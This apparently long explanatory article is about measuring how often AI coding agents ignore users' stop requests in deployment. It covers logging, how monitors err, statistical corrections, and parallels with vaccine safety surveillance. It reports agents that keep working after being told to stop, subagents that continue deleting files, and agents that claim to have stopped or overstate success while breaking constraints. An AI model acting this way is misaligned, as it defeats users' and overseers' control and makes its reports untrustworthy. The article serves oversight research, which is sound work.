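OpenAI has monitored its own employees' coding agents, using GPT-5.4 to read 99.9% of the traffic. GPT-5.4 reads the whole conversation, including the tool calls and the agent's written reasoning, and people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The remaining 0.1% of traffic comes mostly from custom and local set-ups. For the invented service, 0.1% would be 100 turns a day, ten times the number of failures, so the gap could matter if those set-ups are also the ones that handle stop messages badly.

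None of these studies reports what fraction of stop requests agents fail to obey in real use. The closest available figures come from tests such as ShutdownMod. A developer that wants the real rate has to calculate it from its own logs.

### Finding the requests

The developer can start with every message a user sent while the agent was working, then add any other message containing words such as "stop", "cancel", "wait" or "leave it", in any language its users write. Before doing this, it should remove text that the harness inserted on the user's side of the conversation. Baumann and colleagues had to remove interruption markers and system messages before sorting user prompts by topic.

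A model can then discard messages that aren't stop requests, such as "stop the server", which is a task, or "why did you stop?", which is a question. People should read a sample of the discarded messages, and the number of stop requests they could still miss depends on which messages they sample from. If they read 500 at random and find no stop requests, then by the rule of three up to 0.6% of the discarded messages could still be stop requests, or 600 in 100,000. If they instead take the 500 from, say, 3,000 discarded messages that users sent in the middle of a turn and again find none, only up to about 18 of those 3,000 could be stop requests.

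Next, the developer has to check the harness's delivery log to confirm that each request reached the model. In the invented service, a day's messages might reduce to 2,000 requests as follows.

| Invented daily count | Messages |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 3,500 |
| Not a request to stop the agent | −900 |
| Rules for later work, sent when nothing was running | −500 |
| Held by the harness until the work was over | −100 |
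| Stop requests that reached the model in time | 2,000 |

A company that supplies only the model, and not the harness, may be unable to do this. Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests it receives through its API (the interface that lets other companies' software call the model) into sessions. It can see the conversation history that comes with a tool call, so it might see a stop request and the action that followed, but it couldn't tell whether the agent resumed the work later. It might also count the same message many times, because a harness usually resends the whole history with every call. The company that runs the harness is better placed to count.

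### Deciding what each agent did

A reviewer or a model should write down what the user wanted stopped before looking at the agent's response. Otherwise, if the agent halted its tests but kept editing files, it is easy to decide that the user only meant the tests. Hiding the model version also helps keep expectations about an update from affecting the labels.

Many stop requests will also tell the agent to do something else. If a user writes "stop, use the test database", any further change to the original database is a failure, but work on the test database is what the user asked for. Corrections are the most common reason for interrupting Claude Code, so typed stop requests probably include many like this.

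The outcome should then be judged from the agent's tool calls, because its replies are unreliable. In 23% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early. In more than a quarter of those misreported episodes, the agent had also broken a constraint set by the developer and reported meeting it despite visible evidence that it hadn't. The reply is still useful for distinguishing an agent that postpones or refuses to stop from one that continues without saying so.

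The monitor needs every tool call made after a stop request. Tang and colleagues shortened long agent turns by keeping only the beginning and end, down to 500 characters per turn in very long sessions. This made reading whole sessions practical and left users' messages intact, but it could remove the actions that show an agent continuing after a stop request. A list of timestamped tool calls, starting when the model received the request, would be shorter than the full text and more informative.

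Some sessions stay open for days, so it isn't always practical to monitor them until they end, and longer sessions give the agent more chances to resume the stopped work. The developer could monitor for 24 hours after each stop request or until the session ends, whichever comes first, and should count the request only once that window has closed. Otherwise today's requests will look better than last week's because the agents have had less time to resume. Waiting for the window to close adds up to a day to the detection delay.

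When a main agent halts on request, a subagent, which is a second agent it started for part of the job, can carry on. In 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the main agent delegated at least one task to a subagent. Tang and colleagues merged each subagent's output into the main agent's turn, which was reasonable for their question but makes it hard to tell which agent acted and whether it had received the stop request. A log for counting stop requests should record each agent's output separately. If a subagent keeps running, that is non-compliance when the main agent could have ended it, and a harness fault when the harness gave the main agent no way to do so.

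Background processes need their own log entries, with start and end times. If the log recorded only tool calls, a monitor would mark an agent as obeying the stop request while a loop the agent had started kept deleting files.

### Repeated requests and version records

The developer can merge repeated requests into one episode if they concern the same work and the agent didn't halt between them. An episode counts as failed if the agent ignored any request in it, even if it obeyed the last one. If the invented service's 10 daily failures form four episodes, one for each affected session, and every other request is its own episode, the failure rate per episode is 4 out of 1,994, or 0.2%.

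The developer should keep both the merged and the unmerged count, because merging removes only some of the dependence between events. Tang and colleagues found that 52% of sessions had a breakdown when the previous session in the same repository had one, compared with 34% otherwise. Recording an anonymous identifier for the user and the project would let the developer measure this kind of clustering.

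The record of each event should also include the versions of the model, the harness and the instructions. Public logs often lack these details. In 44% of the 20,574 sessions, the log didn't identify the agent, and SpecStory's exports never recorded the model, so the researchers didn't compare models. A developer needs these details to compare versions before and after an update, and should also record how the harness delivered the message.

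A finished record for one event might look like this.

| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Request | "stop deleting files" |
| Sent by the user | 14:02:10 |
| Reached the model | 14:02:31 |
| Work to be stopped | All file deletions |
| Running at that moment | One deletion command, one subagent |
| Later actions | The main agent ends the command at 14:02:35, but the subagent deletes 12 more files by 14:04 |
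| Could the main agent have ended the subagent? | Yes |
| Outcome | Non-compliance |
| Versions | Model B, harness 4.2, instructions of 3 October |

In this example, the main agent could well have replied "I've stopped", and someone reading only the chat would have had no reason to doubt it.

### Who can check the labels

Reading 2,000 such records a day at a minute each would take more than 33 hours, so an automated monitor has to read most of them and people can check only a sample. People need to check that sample because models make mistakes even on a simpler task. Baumann and colleagues asked models whether a user's message was pushback against the agent's last action. Two people agreed on the answer 94% of the time, and the model the researchers chose matched the agreed human labels on 79 of 100 messages. GPT-5.4 matched 83, but it was much more expensive because each decision required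 the whole preceding conversation. The 45.7% pushback rate is based on the cheaper model's labels.

If privacy rules forbid even a small human check, the developer could test its monitor on sessions from its own employees, or from customers who have agreed to share theirs. But employees probably know the product better than most users do, including how to press the stop button, and they may word their requests differently. A monitor that detects "halt the current run" may miss "no no no what are you doing". The developer could reduce this risk by asking a random selection of users who have sent a stop request for consent, then comparing those who agree with those who don't on data it may lawfully record, such as session length and task type.

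### Users who kill the process

SWE-chat omits some of the worst failures because it stores a session only when the developer commits it along with some code. A user who abandons the agent's work altogether leaves no record. Baumann and colleagues estimate how much this could affect their measure of session success, which averages 73.2 out of 100. If 10% of all sessions were missing for this reason and would have scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9. At 30%, it would fall to 51.2.

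A service that logs every session automatically has a smaller version of the same problem. When a user kills the process, as Summer Yue did, the log may end before it shows how the agent responded, or the last part may never leave the user's machine. A user who has learned that typed stop requests don't work may kill the process straight away next time, so the log will contain no stop request to count.

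Suppose that another 20 users a day, beyond the invented service's 2,000 requests, type "stop" and kill the process before the log shows a response. The non-compliance rate is 10 out of 2,020 (0.5%) if all 20 agents would have obeyed, and 30 out of 2,020 (1.5%) if none would have. The 1% of requests with no logged response can therefore change the rate by more than the doubling that the developer wants to detect.

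The missing cases can also hide a change. If an update doubles failures from 10 to 20 a day, but half of the affected users kill the process before the log records anything, the developer will see 10 failures in 1,990 requests and conclude that nothing has changed.

The developer can recover part of the evidence if its own servers handle the calls to the model, because they can keep a copy of what the model received and replied up to the moment the user killed the process. If the model had already issued another command to continue the stopped work, the event is a failure. If it hadn't replied yet, the outcome is unknown, and the developer should report the non-compliance rate both with and without such cases counted as failures. The harness can also record at its next start that the previous session ended abruptly. A daily count of sessions killed within a minute or two of a stop request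 would then be worth watching alongside the non-compliance rate, because the count could rise after an update even while the rate stays flat.

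## How can the true rate be estimated when the monitor makes mistakes?

A monitor that reads every stop request will miss some non-compliant responses and flag some compliant ones. Its sensitivity is the share of non-compliant responses that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of compliant responses that it flags. Suppose the invented service's monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. Even with that accuracy, the raw number of flags would be a poor guide to how often agents fail to stop.

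### Why raw flags mislead

On an ordinary day, the service's agents fail to comply with 10 of 2,000 stop requests, and the monitor flags 8 of those failures. It also flags 1% of the 1,990 compliant responses, or about 20. Most flags are therefore false, because compliant responses outnumber failures by 199 to 1.

| Invented daily figures | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 20 |
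| Failures flagged | 8 | 16 |
| Compliant responses flagged | 19.9 | 19.8 |
| All flags | 27.9 | 35.8 |
| Flags per stop request | 1.40% | 1.79% |
| Share of flags that are real | 29% | 45% |

The flag rate is nearly three times the true rate. When the true rate doubles, flags rise by only 28%, from about 28 to 36 a day. Even without a rise in the true rate, about one day in 12 would have 36 or more flags by chance, so monitor error also makes a rise take longer to detect.

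### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the developer knows the monitor's error rates, it can work backwards from flags to failures. Call the true rate t, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f. Flags come from failures that the monitor catches and compliant responses that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = t × s + (1 − t) × f

Solving for t gives

t = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

For the invented service, the estimated true rate is (1.395% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or 0.5%. After the doubling, the same formula gives 1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' output.

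The developer has to estimate the false positive rate, f, and when failures are rare, a small error in f makes the estimated non-compliance rate badly wrong. The table shows what happens if the developer believes f is 1% but it is really something else. The true non-compliance rate is 0.5% in every row.

| Actual false positive rate | Flags a day | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 19.9 | 0% |
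| 0.8% | 23.9 | 0.25% |
| 1.0% | 27.9 | 0.5% |
| 1.2% | 31.9 | 0.75% |
| 1.4% | 35.9 | 1.0% |

An error of 0.4 percentage points in the false-alarm rate, f, is enough to reduce the estimated failure rate to zero or double it. Errors in the sensitivity, s, matter far less. If sensitivity were really 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would be 0.44%. In general, a small error in f changes the estimate (1 − t)/t times as much as an equal error in s, where t is the true rate. At a true rate of 0.5%, that is 199 times as much. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives this ratio for a related estimator, and it also holds here.

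Measuring f precisely enough takes many labels. If people label m compliant responses, the standard error of f (the typical size of its chance error) is √(f(1 − f)/m). With 1,000 labelled responses this is about 0.3 percentage points, which leaves the corrected rate uncertain by about 0.8 points either way. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.1 points would take roughly 60,000 labelled compliant responses. The service takes a month to receive that many stop requests, and a developer who had labelled them all could count the failures directly.

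### Having people check flagged and unflagged cases

People can remove the false positives by reading the flagged cases themselves. At 28 flags a day and a minute each, this takes about half an hour a day, after which the monitor's false positive rate no longer matters. To estimate how many failures the monitor missed, people also read a random sample of the unflagged cases. In this method, called two-stage sampling, the monitor sorts the cases, then people label all or many of the flagged ones and a small share of the rest.

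Each labelled case is weighted by one divided by its chance of selection. If people read every flagged case, each failure they find there counts as one. If they read 200 of the day's 1,972 unflagged cases, each had about a 10% chance of selection, so a failure found among them counts as 9.9. If a larger service checked only half its flagged cases, each failure found among those would count as two. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a general estimator that uses the same weighting and lets the chance of selection depend on the monitor's verdict and other features of the case.

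The estimate is right on average but very jumpy from day to day. In the invented service, two failures a day escape the monitor.

| Missed failures found in the sample of 200 | How often | Estimated failures | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% of days | 8 | 0.40% |
| One | 18% of days | 17.9 | 0.89% |
| Two | 1% of days | 27.7 | 1.39% |

A single missed failure in the sample more than doubles the estimate, even if the service hasn't changed. A developer who computed the rate daily this way would see an apparent doubling about once a week. Pooling the samples over a longer period makes the estimate more stable. Over 30 days at 200 unflagged cases a day, people would find about six missed failures, and each would move the estimate by at most 0.02 percentage points.

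The developer can also have people read a larger share of the cases most likely to contain missed failures. Suppose that in 200 of the unflagged cases each day, the agent made another tool call after the stop request, and that 90% of the missed failures are among those. If people read 100 of these and 100 of the remaining 1,772, each failure found in the first group counts as only two. This reduces the sampling variance (the square of the standard error) by about 70% for the same amount of reading. But the occasional failure found in the second group now counts as almost 18, so it's worth having several people confirm it.

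When people check every flag, false flags only add to their reading, so it may be worth making the monitor flag more readily. If a looser setting raised sensitivity to 95% and the false positive rate to 5%, people would read about 109 flags a day, but only one failure every two days would go unflagged. A developer who relies on raw flags should instead reduce false positives, for example by using a second model to generate arguments against each flag. If that cut the false positive rate to 0.1% and the sensitivity to 70%, the number of flags would rise by 78% instead of 28% when the true rate doubled.

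### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference also combines many monitor verdicts with a few human labels. It takes the flag rate over all requests and subtracts the monitor's average error, measured on a random sample that people have labelled. If people label 6,000 of the month's 60,000 requests, they would find about 30 failures, while the monitor would have flagged about 84 requests in the same sample. The 54 excess flags are 0.9% of the sample, and subtracting this from the overall flag rate of 1.4% gives an estimated failure rate of 0.5%. The method doesn't require estimates of the monitor's sensitivity or false positive rate, and it is unbiased however bad the monitor is, provided the labelled cases are a random sample of the same traffic.

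A refinement called PPI++ starts with an estimate from the human labels alone and uses the monitor to adjust it. It multiplies the adjustment by a factor chosen to make the final estimate as precise as possible. For the invented service, the best factor is about 0.26, so each flag counts as roughly a quarter of a failure, which makes sense when only 29% of flags are real failures.

The comparison with two-stage sampling below applies the variance formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper to the invented service. The true rate is 0.5%, and every method except the last uses 6,000 human labels over 30 days.

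| Method | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, labels chosen at random | 0.15% to 0.85% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.22% to 0.78% |
| Human labels alone, no monitor | 0.32% to 0.68% |
| PPI++ | 0.34% to 0.66% |
| Two-stage sampling | 0.40% to 0.60% |
| People label all 60,000 | 0.44% to 0.56% |

Two of the corrections do worse than ignoring the monitor. The monitor makes about 22 mistakes a day and the agents fail 10 times a day, so subtracting the mistakes adds more noise than the flags remove. PPI++ avoids this by giving the monitor little weight, but it therefore gains little from the monitor. Two-stage sampling does best because it puts 837 of the 6,000 labels on flagged cases, where most of the failures are.

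The monitor looks more useful in Chen and colleagues' experiments because the outcomes they measured are common. Their simulations used true rates between 10% and 90%. They also used real human votes between pairs of chatbots, where the true win rates were close to 50%. On those votes, PPI++ gave 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. PPI++ still outperforms Rogan-Gladen when failures are rare, but the monitor is less useful. Lee and colleagues likewise find that a corrected judge has its greatest advantage over human labels when the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot votes was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

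### Two ways of modelling the monitor's errors

Sometimes the developer only wants to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this. The test assumes that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit, and the model passes only if there are too few flags to be consistent with that assumption. People label a small set to estimate s and f, which the test uses to convert the limit on failures into a limit on flags. It then lowers that limit to allow for chance in the flag count and uncertainty about s and f, so the test is stricter when there are fewer labels.

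If the true failure rate were at the 1% limit, the invented monitor would be expected to flag 1.79% of requests. With 6,000 labels and 60,000 monitored requests, allowing for uncertainty lowers the threshold to about 1.53%. The service's usual flag rate is 1.40%, so it would pass about 80% of the time. With 1,000 labels, the threshold falls to about 1.19%, and the service would usually fail even though its true failure rate is half the limit.

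The service would almost always pass a test that used only the 6,000 human labels. Feng and colleagues derive a condition that a monitor must meet to improve on human labels alone, and the hypothetical monitor falls short of it by a factor of four. A monitor with 90% sensitivity would need a false positive rate below about 0.2% to meet the condition.

Feng and colleagues tried the method on two datasets of toxic or hateful comments and a third of safe and unsafe chatbot answers. False approvals stayed near the intended 5%, and the test outperformed human labels alone when the judge was good. Prediction-powered methods usually detected safe models more often than their test did, but a hypothetical version of the test given the exact values of s and f outperformed all the other methods. In the abstract they claim a guarantee for finite samples, but their theorem limits false approvals only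 up to an error that shrinks as the labelled set grows. They say the approximation may be poor when failures are rare, as they are for stop requests, and suggest exact binomial intervals as a fix.

Shen and colleagues, a partly overlapping team, estimate t, s and f together. They use maximum likelihood, a standard method that finds the values that make the observed labels and flags most probable, but they restrict s and f to 75% intervals that the labelled data make plausible. With 6,000 labels, the invented monitor's sensitivity would have to lie between about 70% and 86%, and its false positive rate between about 0.87% and 1.17%.

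The restriction makes the estimate steadier but biases it whenever the true value is outside the range, which should happen about a quarter of the time for each of the two rates. In tests on similar datasets, the average squared error was still up to about 9% lower than with existing methods, and up to about 30% lower when cases were also grouped by the judge's confidence, with separate error rates estimated for each group. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, those gains are equivalent to having about 10% and 40% more labels. That helps when labels are scarce, but an estimate based on a handful of failures would still be unreliable.

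Both methods assume that cases are independent, that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same model, and that the human labels are correct. All three assumptions can fail in production logs.

### Failures that come in clusters

One frustrated user can send five stop requests that all fail, and one bug can affect every customer with a certain plug-in on the same afternoon. The number of failures then varies more than it would if each request were independent. The design effect is the factor by which the variance grows. If every user sends m requests, and the correlation between two requests from the same user is r, then

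design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With ten requests per user and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the variance is 1.9 times as large as it would be if the requests were independent, so 60,000 requests give about as much information as 32,000 independent ones. Biyani and colleagues tested each model 60 times on every task or session, so the same correlation there would make the variance 6.9 times as large.

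When failures are rare, a developer can approximate the design effect by squaring the number of failures in each affected session, adding up the squares and dividing by the total number of failures. Suppose the invented service's 10 daily failures come from four sessions, which have five, three, one and one failures. The squares add up to 36, so the design effect is 3.6. Even if people labelled every request, the interval for a month would run from about 0.39% to 0.61%, compared with 0.44% to 0.56% if failures were independent. If the developer raised an alarm at 16 failures a day, chance alone would set it off on about one day in six instead of one in 20.

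The developer can calculate a confidence interval without the formula by resampling users. It draws users at random from the data, with replacement, until it has as many as in the original data, keeping all of each user's requests together. It then recalculates the whole estimate, including the weights and any correction for monitor error, and repeats both steps a couple of thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Biyani and colleagues also used the same draws for every model so that they could compare models on equal terms.

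The developer should resample by the largest group whose members are likely to share a cause. Resampling individual sessions would treat a bug that hit 40 sessions at one company as 40 independent events. If two kinds of grouping matter, such as customers and days, the developer can resample both, as *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) does with judges and subject areas.

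Resampling also can't produce failures that aren't in the data. In Biyani and colleagues' runs without a signature check, Grok 4.6 had no failures on SWE-bench, so its interval was 0% to 0%. When there are no failures, the rule of three, applied to the number of independent groups, gives a more realistic upper limit. Resampled intervals also call for caution when only three or four users account for all the failures.

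### When the monitor changes

The monitor's error rates can change when the developer improves its instructions or when the supplier updates the underlying model. If the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.4%, failures would appear to have doubled, as the earlier table shows. The developer should therefore keep the monitor on one version where it can, and record which version produced each flag.

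A fixed labelled reference set helps to detect unannounced changes to the monitor. It should contain known failures of every kind, and several thousand compliant responses because the false positive rate matters so much. If the monitor's verdicts on the same cases shift from one week to the next by more than its usual run-to-run variation, the monitor has changed. The set also makes the monitor easier to replace. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that the developer can run the new monitor on the existing labelled cases without asking people to label them again. But the developer shouldn't tune the new monitor on those cases, because the measured error rates would then be too low. Feng and colleagues recommend a separate set for choosing a judge.

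Running both monitors on live traffic gives a more direct comparison. In this invented two-week trial, they read the same 28,000 stop requests.

| | Flags | Real failures among them |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors | 360 | Not needed for the comparison |
| Old monitor only | 30 | 10 |
| New monitor only | 142 | 12 |

People label only the 172 disagreements, which takes about three hours. The new monitor catches two more failures but raises 110 more false flags, so its false positive rate is about 0.4 percentage points higher. Because both monitors ran on the same requests, a change in the agents can't explain the difference. The comparison can't reveal failures that both monitors miss, so people still need to keep labeling a sample of unflagged cases.

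### When a new model fails in a new way

A monitor's sensitivity depends on what the failures look like. A monitor that searches for refusals would do badly at detecting models that silently continue working, which is the most common failure in benchmark tests. An update to the agent can therefore change the monitor's error rates even if the monitor stays the same.

Suppose an update doubles the invented service's failures to 20 a day. Ten are of the familiar kind, and in the other ten the main agent halts but leaves a subagent running. If the monitor catches 80% of the first kind but only 10% of the second, it will flag nine failures a day instead of eight. Total flags rise from 27.9 to 28.8 a day, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the non-compliance rate, calculated with the old error rates, is 0.56% when the true rate is 1%. Reading 200 unflagged cases a day would reveal the problem, because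 people would find about eight missed failures in a week, compared with one or two before the update.

Reusing old labels saves money, but it can make either method's estimate wrong. PPI++ takes its starting point from the old labels. If the true rate doubled to 1% while the monitor's error rates stayed the same, PPI++ with last month's labels would give an estimate of only about 0.6%. Rogan-Gladen would correctly give 1%. Lee and colleagues argue for Rogan-Gladen because, in their simulations, it was the only method that remained unbiased when the true rate differed between the labelled and the live data. But Rogan-Gladen depends on s and f being the same for both models.

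Fiedler tested what happens when a judge's error rates differ between models. Two AI judges graded two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on their answers to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges were much worse at grading its answers. When Rogan-Gladen used the same error rates for both models, it put Gemma 33 points behind under one judge and 22 under the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated the difference.

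Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning. These judges were poor, with s − f as low as 0.09, compared with 0.79 for the invented monitor. But when failures are rare, the check could miss a change that matters. If the false positive rate rose from 1% to 1.4%, s − f would fall only from 0.79 to 0.786, but the corrected rate would double.

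Afrin and Shihab show that, without further assumptions, no method that combines old labels with unlabelled new data can guarantee that a judge's stated probabilities are accurate on the new data. This is because two situations can look identical without labels and still need different corrections. In their experiments, as few as 16 fresh labels did better than corrections fitted to old data. Sixteen would be too few for stop requests, since 16 randomly chosen requests would almost never include a failure, but the advice to collect new labels still applies.

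After each model change, human reviewers should again label the flagged cases and a random sample of unflagged ones. If the old version is still serving some users, the reviewers should label its cases too, without knowing which version produced each case. They should add new kinds of failure to the reference set and leave the old cases unchanged so that results stay comparable.

### When the labellers disagree

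Human labellers also produce false positives, and the weights magnify them. Suppose a labeller misreads one in 200 compliant responses as a failure. A daily sample of 200 unflagged cases would then produce one false failure on average. After weighting, it counts as 9.9 failures, so the estimated rate roughly doubles from 0.5% to 1%.

To catch the first reader's mistakes, two more people can read every supposed failure from the unflagged sample, which adds very little work because there are so few. A random selection of the cases marked compliant needs a second reading too, because if only the supposed failures are reread, the remaining errors will mostly be failures that the first reader missed. Readers shouldn't know whether the monitor flagged a case, because they may be more inclined to see a failure if it did.

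Two careful people may disagree over whether an agent was cleaning up or finishing its task without either being mistaken, and a majority vote would hide how much the rate depends on such cases. The developer should therefore carry both the strict and the lenient rate through the whole calculation. If an update appears to raise only the strict rate, the developer should read the disputed cases before concluding that the agent has become worse at stopping.

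Labellers' standards can also drift over months, as they get used to a certain kind of clean-up or as new labellers join. Mixing a few old, unmarked reference cases into each week's queue would show whether people still label them the same way.

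## What does drug and vaccine safety monitoring teach?

People who monitor vaccines and drugs after approval face much the same statistical problem as developers who monitor stop requests. They look for a small rise in the rate of a rare event, using large sets of records that contain mistakes, and they check repeatedly as new data arrive. They have done this for decades, so developers can borrow many of their methods, but some depend on features of medicine that software lacks.

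### Why trials miss rare harms

A company tests a new vaccine in clinical trials before a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Even phase 3 trials, usually the largest before approval, can miss rare or serious harms. *The Safety of mRNA-1273, BNT162b2 and JNJ-78436735 COVID-19 Vaccines* attributes this to small samples, short follow-up, and participants who differ from the people who later receive the vaccine. Pre-release tests of AI agents have similar weaknesses.

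The MMRV vaccine, for example, combines the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) and varicella (chickenpox) vaccines in one injection. *Policy Recommendations for Use of Measles, Mumps, Rubella, and Varicella (MMRV) Vaccine*, a briefing from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives the trial results. Among children aged 12 to 23 months, 21.5% of the 4,497 who received MMRV had a high fever in the following six weeks, compared with 14.9% of the 2,038 who received the two separate injections.

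Fever can trigger a febrile seizure, a convulsion that usually stops on its own and causes no lasting harm. Later studies found about 8.5 febrile seizures per 10,000 MMRV vaccinations in the days of highest risk, and 4.2 per 10,000 after the separate injections. At those rates, the trials would have produced about four seizures in the MMRV group and one in the other group, too few to distinguish a doubled risk from chance. *Combination Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Vaccine in Healthy Children* pooled several randomised trials and still found no significant difference.

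### Voluntary reports

One way to find harms after approval is to ask people to report them. In the United States, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports from manufacturers, health workers and vaccine recipients. *A signal detection method for temporal variation of adverse effect* gives a figure of about 30,000 reports a year. The closest equivalents for agents are complaints to customer support and public posts like Summer Yue's.

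VAERS can't provide the rate of an adverse event, because nobody knows how many people had the same event and didn't report it. *Post-marketing safety surveillance of tetanus, diphtheria, and acellular pertussis (Tdap) vaccine* (2026) also notes that the database has no denominator. People also report more during periods of heightened attention, such as the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, according to *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* (2026).

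The number of doses distributed gives only a rough denominator. Between 2006 and 2020, manufacturers distributed about 35.5 million MMRV doses in the US, and VAERS received 13,325 reports, of which about 1,900 (14%) mentioned fever. In the trials, 2.5% of children aged four to six had a high temperature after a second dose, and the rate after first doses was much higher. If only 2.5% of the distributed doses had led to a fever, there would have been almost 900,000 fevers, so VAERS received fewer than one report per 400. Most parents presumably see no reason to report an ordinary fever, just as most users wouldn't write to support because an agent took one more step after they said "stop".

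Researchers partly make up for the missing denominator with disproportionality analysis, which compares what people report about one product with what they report about others. Suppose VAERS receives these 30,000 reports in a year.

| Invented figures | Reports of seizures | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vaccine | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other vaccines | 290 | 28,710 | 29,000 |

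The proportional reporting ratio is the share of the new vaccine's reports that mention a seizure, divided by the same share for all other vaccines:

(30 / 1,000) / (290 / 29,000) = 3% / 1% = 3

Drug safety teams often investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and chance is an unlikely explanation. But the ratio also depends on the number of reports of other side effects. If the new vaccine were swallowed instead of injected, nobody would report a sore arm, and there might be only 485 other reports. The ratio would then be 5.8, even though the same number of children had seizures.

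A developer could calculate the same ratio for complaints about a new model version, with the same caution. If the update fixed a crash that used to cause half of all complaints, the share about ignored stop requests would roughly double even if agents obeyed as often as before.

### What 15 reports could show about RotaShield

In August 1998, the FDA approved RotaShield, the first US vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the trials, a few vaccinated infants had intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. The difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated infants wasn't statistically significant. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* reports that the package insert still listed the condition as a possible adverse event, and that a search term for it was added to VAERS, the US system for collecting reports of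 health problems after vaccination.

*The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* counts 15 cases of intussusception reported after rotavirus vaccination by 7 July 1999. Health officials temporarily suspended vaccination because of these reports, which couldn't show on their own that the vaccine was responsible. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* gives the usual US rate of intussusception as 18 to 56 cases per 100,000 infants a year. At that rate, if a million infants had each received one dose, roughly 3 to 11 would have developed the condition in the following week by coincidence. So 15 reports could be close to normal or a sign of serious harm, depending on how many infants had received the vaccine, how soon after it they fell ill, and how many cases went unreported.

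A national case-control study compared how many infants with and without intussusception had earlier received the vaccine, and found a raised risk in the two weeks after vaccination. The risk was more than 30 times the usual level 3 to 7 days after the first dose, according to *Intussusception in children under five years of age in Enugu, Nigeria*, and overall there was about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield on 15 October 1999.

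The 15 reports were therefore enough to justify a pause and a proper study, but not to measure the risk. The companies behind the next two rotavirus vaccines ran safety trials large enough to rule out a risk like RotaShield's. Even so, *Childhood Intussusception* reports that studies after approval found one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants with each vaccine. Larger trials can detect rarer harms, but some harms will always be too rare for any trial to detect.

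### Monitoring health records

Active surveillance collects data whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which CDC and several US health care organisations set up in 1990, links each member's vaccinations to later diagnoses. These records provide the number of people vaccinated, which is needed to calculate a rate, and they include a seizure even if the doctor didn't suspect the vaccine. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, includes a known population and frequent transfers of small amounts of data in a list of what makes such a system work. The Datalink has 13 member sites, 11 of which supply health records (HCSRN, *Vaccine Safety Datalink*).

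The Datalink monitors new vaccines using a method called rapid cycle analysis. Before monitoring starts, researchers choose the outcomes, the diagnosis codes for them, the period after vaccination to examine, and a comparison group. Choosing outcomes in advance matters because a search through thousands of diagnoses would turn up some increases by chance. Each week, researchers add new data and compare the number of events so far with the number expected. They use a sequential test, which limits the overall risk of a false alarm despite the repeated checks. If the count crosses the test's threshold, they investigate and read patients' charts before concluding that the vaccine is responsible.

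The FDA's Sentinel system covers drugs as well as vaccines. Health insurers and other partners keep the records on their own computers, run analysis programs that the FDA sends them, and return mostly summary results. Many partners use insurance claims and update their data less often than once a week. The FDA has a separate programme, BEST, for near real-time monitoring of vaccines. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* lists BEST and the Datalink as the main US efforts. Sentinel's arrangement could be useful to a developer whose corporate customers keep their agents' logs private, because each customer could run the same counting program and return only the totals.

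*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 recent studies that used rapid cycle analysis. Its authors all work for Pfizer, which makes vaccines. About 78% of the studies compared rates after vaccination with rates from earlier years, and 44% used a comparison group from the same period; some did both. Rates from earlier years are available from the first day, but they can mislead if doctors have since changed how they record diagnoses or people have changed how often they visit hospitals.

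One of the 18 studies, by Lloyd and colleagues (2022), used three large insurance claims databases to monitor several outcomes after COVID-19 vaccination in more than 16.8 million people aged 12 to 64. The researchers compared the rate of each outcome with an earlier rate from the same database, either for the general population or for people who had received a flu vaccine. The choice of comparison group could affect the result, since people who get flu vaccines may differ in health or see doctors more often. The pandemic also disrupted hospital visits, which made earlier years a less reliable comparison than usual. Hanson and colleagues (2022) instead compared recently vaccinated people with similar people on the same calendar day who were unvaccinated or had been vaccinated longer ago, so any disruption that day would affect both groups.

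### From a seizure signal to new advice

The Datalink's first major success involved the MMRV vaccine. Pediatric News (2008) reported the first signal, CDC's briefing gives most of the other dates, and CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* includes the February 2008 decision.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2005 | The FDA licenses MMRV |
| 2006 | CDC's advisory committee recommends MMRV in preference to separate injections |
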